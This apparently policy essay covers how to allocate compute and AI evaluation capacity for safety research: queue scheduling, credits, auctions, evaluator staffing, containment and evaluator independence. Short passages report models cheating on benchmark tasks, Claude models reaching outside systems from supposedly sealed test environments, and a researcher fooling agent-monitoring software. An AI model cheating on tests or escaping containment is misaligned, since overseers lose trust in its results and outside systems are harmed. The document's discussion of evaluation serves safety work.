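S is the share of the machine that a group is due, and U is the share it has used. The higher a group's F, the sooner its jobs start. A group due 10% that has used 10% has an F of 0.5. If it has used 20%, its F is 0.25, and if it has used 5%, its F is 0.71.

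Old use counts for less than recent use. The default half-life in SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* is seven days, so an hour used a week ago counts as half an hour. If a group with a U of 20% stops running jobs, its U falls to 10% after a week and 5% after two, provided the rest of the machine stays equally busy.

This allows a small team to work in bursts. AIRR's entry-level award averages 4.6 chips over three months, or about 0.084% of Isambard-AI. Suppose the machine used this rule and a team with that award ran 100 chips for a day, using 2,400 GPU hours. With a one-week half-life, the scheduler's running total for a busy machine levels off at about ten days of use, or 1.3 million GPU hours for Isambard-AI. The team's U is therefore about 0.18%. Its score falls from 1 to about 0.22 and takes about eight days to recover to 0.5. The delay matters little if the team spends that time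 analysing its results.

Operators usually combine F with other factors, such as how long a job has waited. In one of SchedMD's sample configurations, fair-share is worth up to 10,000 points and waiting up to 1,000, which a job reaches after two weeks. A group with a score of 0.71 gets about 7,100 points and one with 0.25 gets 2,500, so waiting alone can't make up the difference. The formula also doesn't account for urgency, so a team with ten days to test a model ranks no higher than a team with a year unless the operator gives its jobs extra points.

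Fair-share can give people low priority because their colleagues are heavy users. In SchedMD's worked example, two researchers split an account that is due 10% of the machine. One has used 25% of the machine, and the other has used none of it yet scores only 0.125. *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, by Cox and Morrison, describes Slurm's current default, which ranks accounts by S ÷ U and then ranks the people within each account the same way. Under this method, the researcher who has used nothing ranks ahead of her colleague, but both rank behind everyone in an account with a higher ratio.

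Fair-share affects only the order of the queue, so a group that has used more than its share can still run jobs when the machine would otherwise be idle. Isambard-AI also gives each project a fixed budget of hours, and a job won't start unless the remaining budget covers the full time requested. A fixed budget makes total use predictable, but it can stop a team from using idle chips.

### Priority queues and interruptible jobs

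Some operators avoid that waste with a low-priority queue. COSMA, a supercomputing service at Durham University, has "pauper queues", whose jobs run only on idle capacity and have a shorter time limit. Projects that exceed their quarterly allocation go into these queues automatically. Projects can also use them to finish work for one quarter after their award ends. On ARCHER2, Britain's general-purpose national supercomputer, time in the low-priority queue may not count against a project's allocation, according to ARCHER2's *Monthly Reporting* (2026).

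Operators can also charge extra machine time for faster access. Isambard-AI has a small pool of chips for short tasks such as finding a bug, where a long wait would be disruptive. Under BriCS's *Job scheduling*, each user can run only one job there at a time, on at most 16 GPUs for up to eight hours, and is charged 1.5 hours for every hour used. The surcharge gives people a reason to do routine work elsewhere.

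Low-priority work is more useful to an operator if the scheduler can interrupt it. Otherwise, a job that starts on idle chips at noon may still occupy them when an urgent job arrives at one. An interruptible job releases its chips and restarts later, ideally from a saved copy of its progress. If a job saves its progress every hour, each interruption loses half an hour of work on average. Two interruptions in 24 hours would waste about 4% of the time, plus restart time. Safety work that runs a model on thousands of separate prompts is well suited to interruption, since only the prompts in progress are lost.

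Not every operator interrupts running jobs for urgent ones. NSC's *Scheduling policy and limits* states that a running job on its Swedish GPU machine never has to stop for a higher-priority one. This rule is simpler for users, but an urgent safety test would have to wait for other jobs to finish.

Idle capacity could also shorten the wait for a first experiment. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada reports that many groups without an award get at least as much from spare capacity as they would from the smallest award. Those groups keep jobs in the queue, accept longer waits and ask for few processors at a time. An allocating body could give safety researchers an account limited to idle chips as soon as they pass an eligibility check. They could then start small experiments while experts reviewed their full requests.

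### Why a fully awarded machine can be partly idle

An award entitles its holder to machine time over a whole year or quarter, but how busy the chips are changes from hour to hour. In 2025 the Alliance awarded 101% of the GPU capacity of one cluster, Narval, and 44% of another, Trillium, but these figures don't show how much the chips were used. If award holders use only 80% of their hours on average, a body that awards exactly 100% of its capacity leaves a fifth of the machine idle or available to people without awards. It could instead award 125% and expect the machine to be full, but the queues would become very long if all award holders used all their hours.

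Large jobs leave gaps in the schedule even when many people are waiting. Suppose it is noon, 60 of a machine's 100 GPUs are busy until six, and the next job needs all 100. If the scheduler keeps starting day-long jobs on the 40 free GPUs, the large job may never run. If it leaves them idle until six, it wastes 240 GPU hours. The usual compromise is backfilling, in which the scheduler starts smaller jobs on the free GPUs only if their time limits end by six. If a researcher requests 24 hours to be safe for a job that needs five, the scheduler won't start it in this gap, even though it would finish in time.

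Isambard-AI's main queue limits every job to 24 hours, partly because long jobs make backfilling harder. The 32-day run that Khandelwal and colleagues estimated for a 6.9-billion-weight model would therefore need at least 32 jobs in a row, each continuing from a saved copy of the model. If each job waited six hours in the queue, the run would take 40 days.

BriCS's *Resource Management Model* deliberately accepts some idle capacity, because it puts faster access to small amounts of compute ahead of keeping the whole machine busy. ARCHER2 ran at 94% of capacity in the first quarter of 2026, according to Beech-Brandt, Smith and colleagues (2026). In the simple queue model used above for reviewers, the average wait at 94% load is more than three times as long as at 80%. That ratio is only a guide, since a real machine runs many jobs at once. Still, a body that wants safety researchers to get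 results quickly shouldn't judge its machines by utilisation alone.

A team can also lose hours because of a machine's charging rules. Each group of four GPUs on Isambard-AI comes with 288 processor cores and some memory. BriCS's *Accounting* explains that a job is charged for whichever of these three resources it uses the largest fraction of. A job with two GPUs and all 288 cores is therefore charged for four GPUs, and a team that only ran such jobs would get 5,000 hours of GPU use from an award of 10,000. On the Bulgarian machine described in Discoverer's *SLURM GPU billing*, a project whose jobs take too many processors or too much memory can exhaust a separate budget and lose access to its remaining GPU hours.

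### Unused hours and the end-of-period rush

Hours left at the end of an Isambard-AI project expire. Without expiry, unused hours would pile up, and the allocating body could never be sure how much of next year's capacity it had already promised. But expiry encourages people to use up their hours just before the deadline. BriCS warns that if several projects hoard hours and try to use them at the end, queues will grow and many jobs won't start in time.

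The *AI open access call* shows how bad this could be. Spread evenly over a year, its 8 million GPU hours would occupy about 913 chips. If every team had a twelve-month project and left all its work to the final month:

8,000,000 GPU hours ÷ 730 hours ≈ 11,000 chips.

That is twice as many chips as the machine has. Even one team with the maximum award of 1.4 million hours would need about 1,900 chips for that month, more than a third of the total.

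Under the *AI open access call*, projects have usage quotas over their lifetime, but the published guidance doesn't give the size of these quotas. A looser limit at NSC in Sweden stops a project from scheduling more than one month's allocation of GPU hours at a time. A team can hold work back for a busy month but can't start a year's worth at once.

Some Isambard awards also require a project to use a minimum number of hours each month or quarter, and the project loses any of those hours it doesn't use. For example, if a team has 12,000 hours for a year with a minimum of 1,000 a month, and spends the first two months preparing its data, it loses 2,000 hours before running an experiment.

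A monthly minimum works particularly badly for research that depends on model releases. If a safety team plans to study an open model due in the autumn, a minimum that applies from January makes it use machine hours on something less important. The team could instead file a rough schedule at the start and change it with a month's notice. The operator would still know when to expect heavy use, and could refuse a change if too many teams had chosen the same month.

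Taking back unused hours, which operators often call reclaiming, helps only if somebody else can use them. Time a chip spent idle in March can't be used in June, so the operator is cancelling a claim on future time. It should therefore ask early whether a team that isn't using its hours still needs them, because a late cancellation hurts that team and leaves no time for another to prepare.

ACCESS makes it easier for researchers to return hours voluntarily. The Zwicky Transient Facility's *ACCESS allocation management*, a guide for an astronomy survey, notes that users can always convert unused machine time back into credits and use them on another machine. Researchers lose little by giving up hours, so they have less reason to use them up on unimportant jobs.

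### Credits and exchange rates at ACCESS

ACCESS credits are useful for researchers who don't yet know which machine they need. One credit is worth roughly one hour on one processor core, or a gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. An hour on a GPU costs more credits because it delivers more computing. The centre that runs each machine sets its own rate:

hours received = credits spent ÷ credits per hour

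At an assumed rate of 50 credits per GPU hour, 10,000 credits cover 200 hours. A machine's operator can decline an exchange if the machine is too busy. ACCESS therefore rations popular machines partly by letting operators turn requests down, whereas a market would raise prices.

The programme's designers planned to rely more on prices to divide machine time. In slides, ACCESS (2022) proposed rates that would change with supply and demand, and special rates for particular fields or kinds of software. Boerner, Deems and colleagues (2023), in *ACCESS*, added brief sales and lower rates when energy was cheap. A special rate for safety research could have favoured it without reserving any chips.

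The pilot that followed is much simpler. ACCESS's *Variable Marketplace RP Documentation* describes a base rate, which operators can change but should keep fairly stable, and temporary discounts to attract users to underused machines. Each discount needs a start date, an end date and a description, and a machine can have only one discount at a time. In the example above, a half-price sale in March would turn 10,000 credits into 400 hours.

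ACCESS's *Variable Marketplace* makes clear that the discount depends on when researchers exchange their credits, not on when they run their jobs, so someone who buys hours in a quiet March can use them in a busy September. A sale may draw people from a crowded machine to an emptier one, but it does little to move work to quiet weeks and nothing to move it to hours with cheap electricity. ACCESS has also considered a lower rate for low-priority or interruptible allocations, which would address this problem directly, but its planning document lists the idea as a low-priority proposal.

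Even a perfect system of rates wouldn't apply to most of ACCESS's computing capacity, because the Maximize panel awards it as time on particular machines instead of credits. ACCESS's guides to the pilot don't report how many operators have offered discounts or whether researchers changed machines as a result, so the pilot is not yet evidence for or against flexible rates.

### Auctions with artificial money

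Ivan Sutherland's *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968) describes how users of a shared PDP-1 computer at Harvard in the 1960s used an artificial currency called yen to bid for future time slots. People with more important projects received more yen, and a higher bid displaced a lower one. Users got their yen back after using their time, so nobody had a yearly budget to spend before a deadline.

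Sutherland reported that the price of time rose and fell with demand and that important projects got better access. The auction also avoided the swings in use that monthly accounting periods often cause. His paper describes one small machine and is not a controlled trial, but returning yen to users is a neat solution to the end-of-period rush.

A much larger example is Feeding America, a US charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 food banks. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to the next food bank on a waiting list. The charity didn't know what each food bank already had, so it might offer potatoes to one that had plenty and needed cereal.

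Canice Prendergast, an economist who helped design the replacement, described it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Food banks now bid for truckloads of food in an artificial currency, and those serving more poor people get more currency. The charity redistributes what winners spend, again according to need. A food bank that local farmers supply with vegetables can save its currency for pasta, while a poorer one can buy large amounts of cheap, unpopular food.

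*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the new system raised the value of the food to the food banks by 21%, or about $115 million a year. Food donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds a year. The value estimate comes from an economic model, and the rise in donations may have had other causes too. The improvement in matching food to food banks is therefore the more relevant result for compute.

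Compute has several of the features that made these markets work. An unused GPU hour is lost immediately, even faster than food spoils. Researchers know better than a central office whether a job can wait until Sunday night or would run just as well on an older chip. The currency has no value elsewhere, so a rich laboratory can't use its money to outbid a poor one. An allocating body could also give safety projects extra currency and let them decide when to spend it to get results sooner.

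Other conditions that make bidding work for food banks are missing for compute. Food banks stay in the system for years and bid often, so they can learn the prices, and an unlucky week matters little. A researcher with a three-month AIRR award has hardly any time to learn. Many compute jobs also need all their chips at once, so a team that needs 100 gets nothing useful from winning 60. I would start with a small trial that leaves ordinary awards as they are and gives each team some points to spend on moving urgent jobs up the queue. Points would return after a few weeks, as Sutherland's yen did, and a team that never learned to bid would still have its award.

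### A tenth of the users and nine-tenths of the machine

Between September 2022 and December 2023, about 10% of ACCESS users consumed about 90% of the batch computing, meaning work that runs through a queue without anyone at the keyboard. White and colleagues counted about 11,500 users in that period. On those figures the average heavy user consumed 81 times as much as the average of everyone else:

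(90% ÷ 10%) ÷ (10% ÷ 90%) = 81

Part of the gap comes from counting people separately when they work on the same project. One student may run all the jobs for a group of six. When usage is grouped by project leader, the top 10% of leaders consumed slightly under 80% of the total, and the ratio falls to about 36.

This can be seen as unfair. Established groups know how to write a convincing request, have staff who can adapt software to a new machine, and can cite past use as evidence that they need more. Each award then makes the next one easier to get. Doctoral universities with the highest level of research activity had 71% of the users and 77% of the use over the ten years to 2023, so researchers elsewhere accounted for a minority of both.

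The other reading is that projects differ in size. Training a model with 6.9 billion weights takes thousands of GPU hours, while testing a small model on a few hundred prompts may take one or two, so equal shares would suit neither team. Most ACCESS users submitted fewer than 50 jobs, and many of them were presumably students or people trying out a machine.

The evidence fits the second reading somewhat better. ACCESS approved over 93% of requests in its first year, so rejected requests account for few of the light users. Use was also about as concentrated under XSEDE, before ACCESS made small requests easier. The top research universities' share of use was only a little higher than their share of users, which suggests that the heavy users were not simply those at the richest institutions. But these figures leave out researchers who gave up before applying. A better test would be to ask light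 users whether they stopped because they were finished or because they couldn't get more time.

Both readings support making small requests easy. The lighter 90% of users consumed about a tenth of the batch computing, so if quick approval led all of them to double their use, the extra use would take up only another tenth of it.

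## Allocating evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity is harder to promise than compute. One H100 can replace another, so an allocating body can promise a team 10,000 GPU hours without saying which chips will supply them. But an expert on biological weapons can't stand in for someone who tests cyberattacks, and neither can start until a developer gives them access to the model. Test problems also become much less informative once every new model can solve them or developers have trained models on the answers.

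### What a test needs

An evaluation has six main parts. The costs below are based on assumed prices of $4,000 for a staff-week, $100 for an hour of an outside expert's time and $20 for one model attempt at a task. The price of a vulnerability comes from Chris Canal, who gave it to Axios in 2026.

| Part | Use in a test | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled evaluators | Design the test, run it and read what the model did | $80,000 for 20 staff-weeks |
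| Unspent tasks | Problems that models haven't seen and can't easily solve | $50,000–$100,000 for one unpublished software vulnerability |
| Human baselines | Times that skilled people need for the same tasks | $62,400 for 26 day-long tasks |
| Contained environment | Keeps the model away from outside systems | Mostly staff time |
| Model access | Connection to the model, sometimes with its safeguards off | No market price |
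| Inference budget | Pays for running the model | $27,360 for 228 tasks, six attempts each |

The task counts come from METR, whose test suite is a good place to look for shortages. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and estimated how long they take from the work of people who knew the field but not the particular task.

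METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Results for strong models became less uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the other 26. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" and said it needed still longer tasks.

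Money alone won't produce them quickly. Timing three people on each of the 26 tasks, at eight hours a task, would be cheap:

26 × 3 × 8 hours × $100 = $62,400.

If each task took a working month of 160 hours, the timings would cost about $1.25 million. They would also take at least a month, however much METR paid, and developers would keep releasing models during that time. METR would have to find experts with a month free.

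One way around this is to use problems with known answers. MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, tests whether a model can recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current models can complete some tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. Evaluators can check the copy against the original program, so they need less expert judgement to score it. But this method only covers work that is easy to check, and METR found models much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth, which matter more for some of the worst risks.

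Someone also has to read the results, because an automatic score can't be trusted by itself. METR found that models had cheated in some of their apparently successful attempts at its longest tasks. AI agents can do some of the reading, but not yet very well. Ryan Greenblatt, who used them in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the agents' analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

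Inference is probably the easiest part to supply. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units of text by which developers meter use). A public body could pay for the tokens instead, which would make evaluators less dependent on the companies whose models they test.

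Evaluators can test a closed model only if its developer gives them access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and more evaluators would not have changed that. Once a developer grants access, the main constraint is the number of skilled people, because the same few specialists write the tasks, build the environments and interpret the results.

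### Who holds the capacity

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own staff and test suites. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert, and simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers or do AI research. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

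Other organisations also evaluate models alongside the two institutes. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that it had worked with both institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. Five organisations therefore had to find staff for the same developer. Some overlap is useful because two teams may disagree, but it takes up scarce specialists' time if both run nearly the same test.

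The non-profits are small. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, describes a handful of groups still working out who should fund them, what access they should have and who they should report to.

The resources outsiders find hardest to replace are the laboratories' unreleased models, training records and the staff who built the models. For a joint assessment in February and March 2026, METR needed internal models and unpublished information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The findings were published on 19 May in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes tentative plans for a similar exercise in late 2026. The process had no established template and required substantial effort from company staff as well as METR. If an allocating body pays for more evaluators, the laboratories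 may still have too few staff available to answer their questions.

### What outsiders can use

Software is the easiest part of evaluation capacity to share. Anyone can download Inspect, AISI's open-source toolkit for running evaluations. A researcher writes a set of tasks and a scoring rule, then runs them on any model she has access to. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large-scale evaluations in the cloud. Neither tool comes with a model, computing time or a secret test suite, so the researcher still has to get those elsewhere.

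The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) supplies much more for interpretability on open models. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build NDIF, which uses DeltaAI, a cluster at the University of Illinois. NDIF keeps large models loaded and lets many people run experiments on the same copy.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works. The researcher uses NNsight, a free program, to specify what she wants to record or change inside the model. NNsight turns her instructions into an "intervention graph", which lists the steps and where in the model each one belongs, and sends it to NDIF. NDIF carries out the steps as the model runs and returns the results to her, so she doesn't have to download or load the model.

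Sharing one running copy of a model can save a great deal of GPU time. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest language model on NDIF's list, needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte chips to hold its weights. A researcher who reserved those chips for a week while she planned and ran short experiments would use 1,848 GPU hours. If the same experiments kept a shared copy busy for only five minutes in total, they would use less than one GPU hour.

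NDIF is free for researchers and students, who can install NNsight in minutes and practise on their own machines. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* says users can also request other models, including checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. This would suit the researcher who wants to know why a model behaves better during a test, as long as the behaviour appears in an open model. Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, so studying it may reveal little about the newest closed models.

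Argonne National Laboratory also has a shared service, but for a narrower purpose: it gives users in the national laboratories language and scientific models to apply to their own data, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). A safety researcher needs to change a model's internal values, as NDIF allows, and not just read its answers.

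Closed models are available only on the developer's terms. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three levels, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026):

| Level | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including the biosecurity group SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed |
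| Highest, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions |

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Its lowest level doesn't include freedom to publish. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has published four areas it wants assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication.

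The clearest evidence on waiting times comes from embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with nearly the same access as its staff. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged on 12 September 2026 to take in such evaluators. Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days later, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations after 65 days. These evaluators were well known and had strong support from the companies' leaders, so a researcher unknown to the laboratory would probably wait longer and might not get access.

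### Five demands on the same staff

METR's output suggests that evaluators have already started to move away from tests of single models. Its list of model evaluations has nine reports from 2025 and two from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Its *Featured Research* lists two reviews of companies' methods or risk assessments in late 2025 and five pieces on risk, monitoring or incidents in 2026. Reports vary greatly in size, so the counts are a poor measure of effort. METR also has a good reason for the change, because it thinks regular assessments of a whole company are more promising for finding misalignment than tests of one model at release.

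Incidents take evaluators away from planned work without warning. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones. That is 18 person-days on site, not counting analysis and writing. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

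From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to pay for independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audits are annual, cover whether a developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, and require an auditor with technical expertise in AI safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

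An auditor has a stronger claim to information than most evaluators because, according to Wilson Sonsini, a developer must supply everything reasonably necessary for the audit. But if auditors hire METR's or AISI's staff to check whether companies followed their own safety plans, fewer people will be left to test what the companies' models can do. Accounting and consulting firms could take over some of the work on controls, leaving the specialists free to run those tests.

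Embedded work can occupy a team for months. Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI's pilots are shorter. Apollo has a team of six there for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. (Transluce is a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI systems.)

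At 20 staff-weeks for a pre-release test, Apollo's team could have done about five tests in that time:

6 people × 17 weeks ÷ 20 ≈ 5 tests.

The embedded team may still be the better investment. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic was able to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents with modest effort. The researcher could not have learned this through access to the finished model alone.

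In practice, independent research has the weakest claim on evaluation capacity. Releases have dates, audits have legal deadlines and incidents make the news, but a study of how to detect deception can always be postponed another month. Yet evaluators need such research to replace tests that are no longer adequate for current models.

### Twenty evaluators and too many releases

Imagine a public institute with twenty evaluators who each work 46 weeks a year. It has 920 staff-weeks, and each pre-release test takes 20. With 30 releases in a year:

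920 − (30 × 20) = 320 staff-weeks left for researchers.

With 46 releases:

920 − (46 × 20) = 0.

Releases have gone up by about half, and researchers have lost all their evaluation time. This could happen without the institute deciding to stop helping researchers, if it accepted every release for evaluation.

Even in the quieter year, the 320 staff-weeks may be less useful than they look. Suppose only three of the twenty evaluators can judge biological risks, and each test needs five weeks of their time. Together they have 138 weeks, enough for 27 tests, so the institute can't fully test all 30 models even though the other evaluators have plenty of time left. It should publish how much time it has in each specialty, because the total alone would mislead applicants.

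Whether the institute can test every model also depends on when the models are released. The institute could work as four teams of five, with each team finishing a test in four weeks. If five developers released models in the same month, one model would go untested, even if few models were released during the rest of the year.

The simplest approach is always to run pre-release tests first and give researchers the remaining time. This order is reasonable in an emergency, because most of the harm from a missed release test may come soon after release. As a permanent rule, it would make researchers bear all the delay in every busy period, and the queue formula implies that their waits would become very long well before the institute reached full capacity.

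A reserved share gives researchers some protection. If one slot is a team of five for four weeks, the institute has 46 slots a year. Suppose it reserves nine of them, just under a fifth:

| Rule | 30 releases | 46 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Releases always come first | 30 tests, 16 slots for researchers | 46 tests, none for researchers |
| Nine slots reserved for researchers | 30 tests, 16 slots for researchers | 37 tests, 9 slots for researchers |

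The reserve does not reduce model testing in the quieter year. In the busier one, the institute can either leave nine of the 46 models untested or test them all with about 16 staff-weeks each instead of 20. The shorter tests might miss something, but a minor update to an existing model seldom needs as much work as a completely new one. The nine reserved slots could support 45 outside projects of four staff-weeks each.

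Researchers also need to know when evaluators will be available. Someone who needs two evaluators in May must have her tasks ready by then, and perhaps hire an assistant to analyse the results. She can plan for this if the institute lets people book slots in advance. Developers can book too, but they often change their release dates, so a system that relied only on bookings would leave evaluation teams waiting for models that don't arrive on time.

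A mix of rules would work better than any single one. The institute could reserve nine slots, open them for booking each quarter and keep a standby list of researchers who are ready to work on open models. If a developer missed its date, someone from the list could use the team. After a serious incident, the institute could take over a release slot first and use the reserved slots only if necessary, promising to return the time in the next quarter.

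Embedded work needs its own limit. Six evaluators placed in one laboratory for a full working year would use 276 of the institute's 920 staff-weeks, almost as much as the 320 that researchers get in the quieter year. Auditing eight developers at 40 staff-weeks each would use all 320. Charging developers for audits and using the money to hire extra staff would help, if the institute could find people to hire.

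### Containment and vetting

Incidents in the summer of 2026 gave developers a strong reason to be more careful about tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its own Claude models had reached outside organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic then paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Before resuming them, it strengthened its test systems and set new requirements for outside testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

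The risk is greatest when evaluators want to know what a model could do without its usual safeguards. METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its test, as well as the final version. If the final version refuses to carry out an attack, evaluators learn that the safeguards worked, but not whether the model was capable of the attack.

Containment keeps such a model in an environment where it can do no damage. Evaluators generally block connections to outside systems, give the model simulated targets, record its actions and make sure a person can stop the test. They have to check that these safeguards work before the test begins. Remote access through the developer's servers protects the model's weights from theft, but it can expose the test questions to the developer. Evaluators who want to reuse those questions need the developer to promise not to train on them.

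Vetting evaluators can cover their identity, employers, financial interests and computers. Their organisation also has to protect what it receives. METR (2026) says it has security tests and audits at least once a year, reviews who has access to its systems and escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. A university team without its own security staff would struggle to do as much.

Suppose an environment takes three weeks to build, vetting the team takes four, and the test takes one. If these happen one after another, the whole process takes eight weeks. If the institute builds the environment while it vets the team, the process takes five. If both are ready beforehand, only the week of testing remains. Only the last arrangement would fit into a ten-day window before a release.

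It therefore makes sense to vet people before they have a project and keep their clearance valid for a year or two. The institute could also keep a few standard environments ready in advance. It should match the checks to the danger. A study of whether an open chatbot flatters its users doesn't need the same clearance as a test of an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off, and a single strict process for both would delay a lot of harmless work.

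Pre-vetting can keep new teams out. A new team may have better ideas than the teams already cleared, but without clearance it cannot prove itself when an urgent test comes up. The institute could vet some newcomers every quarter, even when it has no immediate work for them.

### Independence and safe harbour

Developers grant access voluntarily, so they can attach conditions to it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. METR's later arrangement with Anthropic is much better because METR can publish without approval. If Anthropic removes confidential details, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

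OpenAI's embedded pilots are more restrictive. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no industry standard exists yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

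Some of the terms also limit what readers will learn. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, and that Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which helps readers tell a finding of no problem from a lack of permission to report one.

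Evaluators' access also depends on employees' willingness to talk. CNBC reported that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now be more cautious when answering evaluators' questions.

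In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks for access like that of senior employees, control over published conclusions, evaluators with different views, openness about methods and terms, and protection from retaliation. It accepts redactions to protect security, privacy and trade secrets, but only through a process with a time limit. Those exceptions seem reasonable. Without the time limit, a developer could effectively veto a report by delaying it indefinitely.

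The letter also says evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, would have difficulty meeting that rule. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

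Non-profits can also have conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's standard for evaluators misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and can't stop a company from using future access as a reward. He doesn't show that any particular evaluation was biased. His point about future access is still the hardest to answer, since even an evaluator who takes no money depends on the company for future access.

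A public institute can remove part of this pressure by giving evaluators contracts that continue regardless of what the evaluators find, but the rest will remain as long as developers can refuse access. A legal right to test certain models would reduce the pressure further, though the institute would also have to decide who may use that right.

Legal safe harbour addresses a different obstacle, the risk that researchers will be sued or lose their accounts for good-faith safety tests. It is a promise, in a company's terms or in law, that those who follow stated rules will face neither. Without it, finding a way around a public chatbot's safeguards may break the terms of service, so a researcher may wait weeks for permission or choose a safer subject. Safe harbour lets her start the same day and report what she finds.

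A safe harbour would speed up research on released models without taking evaluators' time. However, it wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models, and one company's promise doesn't bind anyone else. If a model under test broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue. A sensible safe harbour would therefore require containment for any test that could affect outside systems, but let researchers ask a public chatbot ordinary questions without advance approval.

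## How allocation turns into licensing, and rules that prevent it

A developer can refuse access to its own model for any reason, but a public body that allocates capacity should follow rules. As those rules accumulate, the body can start to act like a licensing authority. Allocation becomes licence-like when officials grant permission case by case, with open-ended discretion and no binding time limit. Besides meeting the conditions and waiting for free hours, an applicant then needs officials to agree that her research should happen.

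### One reasonable step at a time

A scheme might give 10,000 GPU hours to any university team with a safety project. One official would check each form, and teams would get an answer within a week.

In the second year, a team uses its hours to train a commercial chatbot. After a newspaper reports this, the minister requires every project to have "clear public benefit". The requirement comes with no test, so the official has to use her judgement, and she starts asking applicants for longer explanations.

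In the third year, three other bodies ask to approve requests too, among them the security ministry and the university that runs the machine. Suppose each of the four approves 90% of requests and answers 80% of them within a month. If they decide independently:

Approved by all four: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

Answered by all four within a month: 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

A third of requests now fail and most take more than a month, although no single body is especially strict or slow. (Real officials tend to object to the same requests, so the true figures would be somewhat better.)

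A team with an award to study one open model wants to switch to a stronger one that came out last week. The four bodies approved only the original project, so the team has to ask all four for approval again.

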